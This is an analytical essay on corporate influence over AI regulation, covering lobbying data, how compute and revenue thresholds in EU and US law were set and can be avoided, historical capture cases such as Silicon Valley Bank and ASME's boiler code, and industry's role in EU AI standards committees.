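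Lobbying is better documented than most other ways companies reach the people who write the rules. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues report both sets of figures and mention a trade association that spent $25 million on advertisements about good uses of AI.

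Spending on elections has grown since then. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the super PAC has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. The paper also reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election.

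These amounts are weak evidence of influence over any particular rule. A company may spend heavily because it is losing, and the money may also serve other interests. Musk had many interests in that election besides AI. American lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on and its total spending, but the company doesn't have to divide the total by subject, so a large technology company's figure also covers tax, competition law and government contracts.

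Spending can also understate influence. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those it saw as hostile to technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If some of them dropped a bill as a result, the announcement affected policy before the firm had spent anything on their races. Companies can also influence agencies through contact that costs almost nothing, such as a phone call from an engineer.

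### What researchers have counted in AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked experts which channels matter most. In 17 interview sessions in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, they spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table lists the channels that came up most often and two that hardly anyone thought important.

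| Channel | What companies do | Sessions (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or steer research that policymakers use | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
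| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt formal processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |

The interviewers showed each expert a list of channels and asked which were most relevant. The counts therefore measure how many experts considered a channel important, which could differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. Experts will also know more about public hearings than about private threats. The sample was small and not random.

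Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many worried about industry's influence. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. There was little to capture in early 2024, since the United States was not yet enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI. The finding is now more than two years old, and several laws have passed since.

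Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%.

The total depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 from a collection they had built while discussing capture, and each contained at least one mechanism. They selected the other 75 by title from Reuters stories published around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and 11 of these contained none. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Companies were presumably lobbying just as hard in both cases, so the difference must come mostly from what the articles were about.

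A count like this measures news coverage, so it includes an event only if a journalist hears about it and thinks it worth a story, which private meetings rarely are. The coders noted whether an article described a mechanism, but did not check whether the mechanism changed a policy. Several of the most common entries, such as disregarding copyright or privacy law, don't require influencing a policymaker. The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. The increase may reflect more aggressive companies or greater interest from reporters.

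Coding the articles also required judgement. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped entries on which they could not agree. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or establish what causes it. That is right, but it fits poorly with their conclusion that the public should treat capture as an emergency. The list of mechanisms is probably more useful than the total.

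Tran and colleagues examined what companies tell agencies in writing. They collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal requests for comment on AI, leaving out short submissions and mass-produced letters, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were using public comments to overwhelm agencies with research, their comments should have cited many sources.

In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations also cited significantly more sources than businesses did in comments of the same length, and only individuals cited fewer. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations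 came from just 38 organisations, and civil society groups were the largest category among them.

This result counts against the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding the public record, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of information capture. A company that says little and cites less may be withholding what it knows. It can also describe its own test results without citing anything, and an agency might find those more useful than a list of articles. Trade associations, many of which represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave legal citations to them.

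Tran and colleagues could not measure what happened in private, or whether any comment changed a rule. Many of the requests had not led to a regulation. In the EPA study, industry's informal contacts before a proposal far outnumbered the comments that followed it, so the public record can be misleading on its own. AI companies may work the same way, but their thin public comments don't prove it.

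### What regulators need, and two remedies

Shutting companies out would make many rules worse. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said the agency brought industry in early because otherwise it would consult textbooks and write "rules that are ridiculous". Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

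Officials need companies' expertise at least as much in AI as in other industries, because companies know how they train their models, what their internal tests found and which safeguards users have bypassed. Companies also have an honest interest in workable rules, since badly designed ones hurt their business. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the dominant companies supplying this expertise as "not disinterested". Officials therefore need a way to use what companies know without taking their word for it.

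A contact register, which is a public list of the meetings and messages between officials and outside groups, would help people outside government see who is supplying the information. The European Commission has one for its senior members, which let campaigners work out industry's share of the meetings on AI. Haeder and Yackee's study of White House reviews also depended on a record of meetings, along with a comparison of rule texts before and after review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

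Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. A public register of meetings shows that a company had access, but not what anyone said or whether it made a difference. Some contact would also move to dinners and conferences that the register doesn't cover. The register would be much more useful if it began before the first draft of a rule and included any wording or data that companies handed over. Anyone could then compare a company's draft with the agency's, which is better evidence of influence than a list of meetings. Companies might share less if they expected publication, so the register would need some protection for trade secrets and security information.

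Officials also often cannot tell a sound claim from a self-serving one, and hiring technical staff into government would address this. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for expertise in government, including full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that works on measurement and standards. An engineer who has trained large models can ask why a company left out a particular test, and can sometimes run it. Hiring such staff seems more promising than a register because they can improve a rule before it is final.

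Governments struggle to keep technical experts. AI companies want the same people and can pay them more, and an official who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to annoy it. Limits on taking industry jobs after leaving government would reduce that risk but would also put off some good candidates. Company-funded posts are cheaper for governments but bring back the original conflict of interest. Even an excellent engineer can't check results that a company never hands over, so public expertise depends on laws requiring companies to report information and give access to their models.

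## Which developers and models the thresholds cover

Whether an AI law covers a developer often depends on a figure that only the developer knows precisely, such as the compute it used to train a model. The rules that define the threshold are public, and companies can try to change any of them. The metric is what the law measures, and the cut-off is the number at which duties begin. Exemptions release some developers that pass the cut-off. An aggregation rule determines what is added together, for example whether several training runs count as one. An updating procedure determines who can change the cut-off later.

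A developer just above the threshold gains if the legislature raises it. The developer may gain as much if the law counts each training run separately, a change that few people outside the industry would notice. A company with a small model and millions of users gains when the law measures compute instead of users.

### Counting training compute

The rule of thumb that training compute is about six times parameters times tokens reflects the roughly six operations per parameter that chips perform for each token. Running the model forward takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backward to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic. The earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, came to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, a real model of nearly this size, the Austrian regulator RTR puts training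 compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*.

The developer in the example could stay below 10²⁵ by training on 4 trillion tokens, though this would probably make the model worse. It could also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each token. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active at a time, the estimate falls to 3.6 × 10²⁴. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. V3 competed with leading American models with about a third of the compute set as the European threshold. This isn't evidence that DeepSeek was avoiding the threshold, because it had good reasons to save compute regardless of European law.

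The European Commission (2025) also describes a hardware-based estimate, which is calculated from the chips instead of the model. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the developer says it used 35% of their capacity, the total is 1.09 × 10²⁵. If it says 30%, the total is 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, and an outsider would struggle to tell which percentage is right.

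The rule for which compute counts can matter just as much. A developer might spend 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its main training run and another 4 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Only the combined total exceeds 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act counts the two together, along with compute used to generate artificial training data. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These rules address part of Hooker's complaint in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments had specified FLOP so loosely that companies could easily exploit the gaps.

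### French firms and American banks

Firms have escaped older thresholds both by staying below them and by getting them moved. In France, many labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Using French data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that these laws burden firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP. The estimated loss to the economy falls to 0.9% of GDP under the assumption that wages can adjust freely.

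Some of these firms may have had more staff than they reported. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues reported in 2022 that under-reporting of staff explains much of the gap at 50 employees. An AI developer near a compute threshold could likewise either use less compute in training or report less than it used. No one can yet detect a similar pattern in AI, because too few models are near the thresholds and too many of the compute figures are outsiders' guesses.

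After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold. His bank had about $40 billion and was growing, and he argued that its business carried little risk. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The next year, the Fed wrote lighter rules for most of those banks. Silicon Valley Bank had about $212 billion at the end of 2022 and failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

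Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure. It found that the bank's managers had failed to manage basic risks, and that supervisors had seen some of the problems without forcing the bank to fix them quickly. It also found that lighter rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had made it harder for supervisors to act. Under the old rules, the bank would have had to pass a full test of whether it held enough easily sold assets to survive a run. By the review's estimate, it would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

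The review did not settle whether the old threshold would have saved the bank. Managers who faced the liquidity test might have held different assets, but the Fed's stress tests at the time focused on recessions rather than the sharp rise in interest rates that hurt the bank. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, disputed that the lighter rules were to blame.

It also did not show that the bank's lobbying influenced Congress. Many mid-sized banks wanted the same change, and some regulators also thought $50 billion was too low. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor responsible for regulation, had suggested $100 billion in 2014. At that level, Silicon Valley Bank would have come under the stricter rules in 2021. A critic who wants to show capture would therefore do better to ask why Congress chose $250 billion than why it raised the threshold at all.

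### How the EU arrived at 10²⁵

The European dispute was at first about whether to use compute as a criterion at all. In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body that represents national governments), proposed three tiers of rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Transparency rules would apply to all foundation models. Stricter rules would apply to "very capable" models, identified by compute, and to widely used systems, identified by their number of users.

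Companies objected to both metrics. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the German developer Aleph Alpha joined, claimed that compute and capability were not correlated beyond a model being large. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) conceded that they were associated if the design, training method and data stayed the same. It still called compute thresholds unsuitable, partly because small models could be dangerous, and compared testing a model's performance to crash-testing a car.

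Google wanted binding rules only for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes to decide which advanced models needed more scrutiny. The European AI Forum accepted documentation duties and internal testing for all models, but wanted no further obligations for developers that published their models and risk documents. Neither proposal does much to address the concern that compute thresholds miss dangerous small models, which is a reasonable argument for testing more models.

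In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes a sudden reversal under pressure from national AI companies, and says Parliament's negotiators reportedly left a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

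Company pressure probably mattered. Fortune (2023) described Mistral's lobbyist Cédric O as a close ally of President Macron, and Aleph Alpha had funding from the German companies SAP and Bosch. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main German and French business associations also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the tiers. But both governments wanted successful AI companies at home and might have resisted the rules even with little lobbying, so it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made.

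The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the Spanish presidency's next compromise, dated 28 November. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities above 10²⁶ FLOP, and as having wide reach once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting either threshold would trigger the stricter duties, unless the developer could show that its model was an exception. The Commission could update both numbers.

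The final deal, less than two weeks later, set the compute threshold at 10²⁵, ten times lower. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to raise the threshold, but these failed to raise the compute figure. Companies did better on other parts of the threshold. The user count became one of several criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model, so passing 10,000 business users no longer triggers the stricter duties automatically. Open-source models that pose no systemic risk are also exempt from some documentation duties, though the European AI Forum had requested a broader exemption.

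As far as outsiders knew, few models crossed the new threshold. A 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog named GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and one or two others. Models below the threshold had only light transparency and copyright duties, so the European companies that had campaigned hardest against the rules mostly avoided the strict ones. According to Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position*, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, complained that the hurdles for large models were unfair to new entrants. This seems odd, because at that point the hurdles applied mainly to the established American companies. He may have been thinking of the models that European companies hoped to build next.

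Companies gained a great deal compared with what Parliament had wanted, which was substantial requirements for all foundation models, but they lost compared with the code of conduct without binding rules that the three governments had wanted. The published drafts do not show why the threshold fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, though negotiators' notes might.

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies train existing models further. Regulators then have to decide whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it. The European Commission consulted on this in spring 2025 and answered in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's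 duties if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute.

For the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), or under 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP here. A company would have to use more than 33 times that amount to reach the threshold. The Commission expected few current modifications to do so, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

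This rule is generous to the many European businesses that adapt other companies' models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as a way to support innovation. It probably spares thousands of harmless projects a lot of paperwork. But the danger of a modification has little to do with its size, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original developer used takes as its limit one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, this lowers the modifier's limit from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret therefore makes its customers more likely to fall under the law. This would affect few of them today, because hardly any modification comes near either limit.

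The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), when the original developer trains its model further, the result remains part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute the training uses. The developer therefore doesn't have to restart its paperwork after a major upgrade, but it also can't shed its duties by calling the upgrade a new, smaller project.

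### The American line and the revenue test

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, state bills had adopted the 10²⁶ threshold and added a monetary criterion.

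| Rule | Test for the stricter or main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption) | In force |
| US executive order (2023) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological models | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in compute costs | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
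| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Some large companies had asked for a compute threshold before the executive order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites statements by OpenAI and Microsoft from May 2023. OpenAI suggested a threshold for capability or for resources such as compute, and Microsoft thought compute might be the best option at the time. These statements don't show that either company chose 10²⁶. They also placed little burden on the companies, since no model then in use met the order's threshold, as Hooker notes.

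Pistillo and colleagues note that the first version of SB 1047 relied on 10²⁶ FLOP alone. The cost test was added while the bill was before the legislature. The version that passed also covered fine-tuned models, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. As chips get cheaper, a cost test exempts models that a compute test alone would cover.

In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a transparency law that would exempt smaller companies, and suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Anthropic may have influenced California's choice of revenue as a metric, but the law the state passed that September set the threshold at $500 million, which covers fewer companies than $100 million would. New York's legislature first passed a test based on $100 million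 of compute spending. After technology companies lobbied against that bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

A revenue test protects start-ups, which makes it harder for a large developer to use the law against them. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A new laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have no sales. California's stricter duties would not apply to it, even though the model would be just as dangerous as if Google had built it. A test that also counted spending, as Anthropic suggested, would cover that laboratory.

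California also adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Without that rule, a company with $50 billion in revenue could stay below the revenue threshold by putting its AI research in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

### Does compute track danger?

Supporters of compute thresholds treat compute as an indirect measure of danger. Pistillo and colleagues argue that it tracks performance well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that it has practical advantages over other metrics. Developers can estimate it before training, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so the threshold doesn't cover universities and small firms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar case and treats capability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds.

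The main advantage of a compute threshold over a capability test is that it lets a regulator act earlier. A capability test needs a finished model, and by then someone may already have stolen the model or the company may already be using it internally. Compute thresholds are also harder to dispute than test results, since a company that dislikes a result can challenge the test.

Hooker replies that no government has justified its number, and that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. One of her examples is that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The example is less striking in compute, because Falcon used only about five times as much despite having over 22 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the rule of thumb Llama used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon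 3.8 × 10²⁴. The example does show that a later model can do better with a fifth of the compute, but both models are well below 10²⁵, so it is weak evidence about models near that threshold.

Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a developer that trains its own models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presented her argument to policymakers. Cohere would have benefited from fewer thresholds, but it also asked governments to define more clearly how companies should count FLOP, which would make the thresholds harder to avoid. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the evidence, most of which is sound.

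The case against relying on training compute has become stronger since 2024. Developers now get better answers by spending more compute on running a finished model (inference compute), for example by having it generate many attempts or reason at length before it replies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and a British code of practice, and found that all three ignore inference. Ansari suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, but even a tenth of that gain would be enough for the model to match one at the EU's threshold.

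*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that gains from more inference compute level off, and that a model of GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would also cause problems because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model might fall below the threshold for a student and above it for a bank.

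Distillation is another way to get more from less training. A developer uses a large model to teach a small one, which then performs nearly as well. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the small model could stay below 10²⁵. The firm adds that this might not work in Europe, because the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities. California and New York have no equivalent way to cover a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶, although the first version of New York's bill covered some models distilled from frontier models.

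Compute still seems useful as a first filter, since developers usually build new capabilities into their largest models first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* bases its defence on this pattern. But a filter for the newest capabilities will gradually miss older ones as they come to require less compute. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help someone make a weapon today, a model trained with 10²⁵ may be able to do so in a few years, and the danger will be no smaller.

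### Revising the number

The European threshold covers more and more models, mostly because developers have bought more chips while the threshold has stayed the same. This increase did not require any lobbying. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the European threshold.

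Lobbying may still affect whether the threshold changes. The French government asked for an update in January 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By then, outside estimates put Mistral's largest model above the 10²⁵ threshold, so raising it would probably have helped a French company. But Bertuzzi reports that experts had also urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission eventually raises the threshold, France's interest alone won't show regulatory capture.

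It isn't clear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and the compute needed to reach any given capability halves. After three years, a legislature that wants to cover only the leading models would raise a threshold of 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶. One that wants to keep covering every model as capable as the first ones above the original threshold would lower it to about 1.3 × 10²⁴. Both updates are legitimate, though they differ by a factor of 512. Most companies will argue for the higher one.

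Scheduled revision would at least force someone to make this choice openly. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The EU lets the Commission change the threshold itself, which is faster, but without a deadline the Commission can put off the decision. With a deadline, however, companies know when to lobby, and they have better data on their models than the officials who must decide.

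Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. This would leave less to lobby over each year. But if the law covered the top 5% by compute, it would cover 10 models in a year with 200 releases and 20 in a year with 400, even if all the extra models were tiny. A developer also couldn't know whether the law covered its model until its competitors had released theirs.

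A scheduled review would work better if the law stated what the threshold is for. The agency could then publish the capability tests used to set each proposed threshold, including results for models just below the old one, and explain how any change serves that purpose. If a company persuaded the agency to raise the threshold, outsiders could see which models the change exempted. The agency would need access to the models to run these tests, but developers of models below the threshold currently have little duty to provide it.

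## How standards and codes of practice are written

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and to use sufficiently representative data, but it gives no number for either. An engineer testing a hiring tool needs to know, for example, how large a gap in error rates between men and women is too large. Legislators left most such details to standards bodies, private organisations where company employees do much of the work.

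The EU uses harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a request to a recognised standards body. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, which bring together national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

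Working groups of individual experts write the drafts and try to reach consensus. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment at this stage without joining a standards body. The working group reviews the comments, and the national bodies vote on the result, with larger countries' votes counting for more. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026), the technical board above the committees has one representative per country. Groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment attend it only as observers.

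The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins. The European Parliament and national governments can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference. A company may also prove its compliance without using the standard, but this is riskier and usually more work.

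Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work. They attend meetings, explain the Act and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. It can therefore reject a standard that contradicts the Act. This check is weakest where the Act is vague, because a lenient reading of a word like "acceptable" may not contradict it.

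### A boiler part and a plastic tube

Much of what companies do inside standards committees stays private. Two American lawsuits are exceptions, because the courts obtained internal documents and sworn testimony.

The US Supreme Court case *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned a safety device for boilers. A boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest point visible on the gauge. ASME was a non-profit association, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a rival version that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, because water in a boiler surges and bubbles, which can make the level seem to dip for a moment.

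In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied with the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff referred the letter to Hardin, as they usually did with the chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. By treating his answer as "unofficial", he avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.

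The answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, warned that with a time delay, nobody could be sure the water would stay above a dangerous level. This doesn't follow, because an installer can place the device high enough for the fuel to stop in time despite the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained the next year, by which time James chaired the subcommittee. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. In 1974 ASME investigated and cleared its officials without learning of James's role, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its other assets for salvage.

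The Supreme Court held ASME liable, reasoning that customers had trusted the letter because of ASME's reputation and that only ASME could supervise its committees properly. The three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about this code alone. They also noted that the companies behind the scheme had settled for $800,000 in total, while the trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, an award that an appeals court had already found excessive. After the affair, ASME began publishing its answers to technical inquiries, which makes it much harder for one officer to issue a private ruling against a competitor.

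The case also produced evidence of intent, which critics of industry influence rarely get. In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it for the company's market share of over 70%. The memo meets Carpenter and Moss's demand for such proof, at least for the company's general approach to the code.

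In the other case, steel companies kept a competitor's product out of a code by packing a vote. Carlon made plastic tubing that carried electrical wires through walls and floors and competed with steel tubing. In 1978 it asked the National Fire Protection Association, another private body, to allow the tubing in the National Electrical Code. Most of the country used this code as law. At the US Supreme Court hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the lawyer for the steel company Allied said that 26 states had adopted it word for word and 19 with amendments.

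The association's expert panel approved the tubing in December 1979, and the decision went to a vote at the annual meeting in May 1980. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied agreed with other steel companies to recruit new members who would vote against the tubing. Allied itself paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Carlon lost by 394 votes to 390. If Allied's recruits all voted as planned, Carlon would have won by 390 to 239 without them.

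Carlon sued, and a jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process by packing the meeting. It awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, which is exempt from American antitrust law. The trial judge accepted this argument, but an appeals court rejected it, and the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. The Court held that the exemption doesn't protect companies with a financial interest when they vote on a private association's standard, at least for the harm that the standard itself does in the market.

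It's less clear that the public lost. Allied's lawyer told the court that the lower courts had acknowledged scientific evidence that the tubing was dangerous in a fire. The association's directors later rejected the tubing again, partly because of unresolved doubts about safety. The code finally allowed it, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. Allied clearly corrupted the vote, but a critic would also have to show that the tubing was safe enough in 1980 to call the outcome capture.

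### Who sits on the European committee

People on JTC 21 describe a tactic like Allied's, but with employees spread across national delegations instead of recruits at a meeting. A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, pay each membership fee and ask to join each delegation. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC also recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company.

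Corporate Europe Observatory, which gets most of its money from foundations, tried to count the committee's members. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list, so it searched online, largely on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part, and found 143.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
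| None of these groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, which usually sent one person each. The large American companies sent more, with four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. The Chinese company Huawei also had four.

The count covers less than half of the committee. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts JTC 21's membership at over 300 experts. If it had exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 26%, if the 78 people counted were the only ones, to 78%, if every uncounted member also worked for one. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't. But the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry supplied most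 of the participants, so the basic finding is probably right. The Commission regarded this as normal for highly technical work, and added that civil society clearly had more experts here than on other safety standards.

The number of members matters partly because standards work takes so much time. ITU reports that staff of big technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on it, presumably counting several employees together. Civil society groups and small firms lack the money and time to keep up. Consultants make it harder to tell who is taking part, since they don't have to declare publicly which client is paying them.

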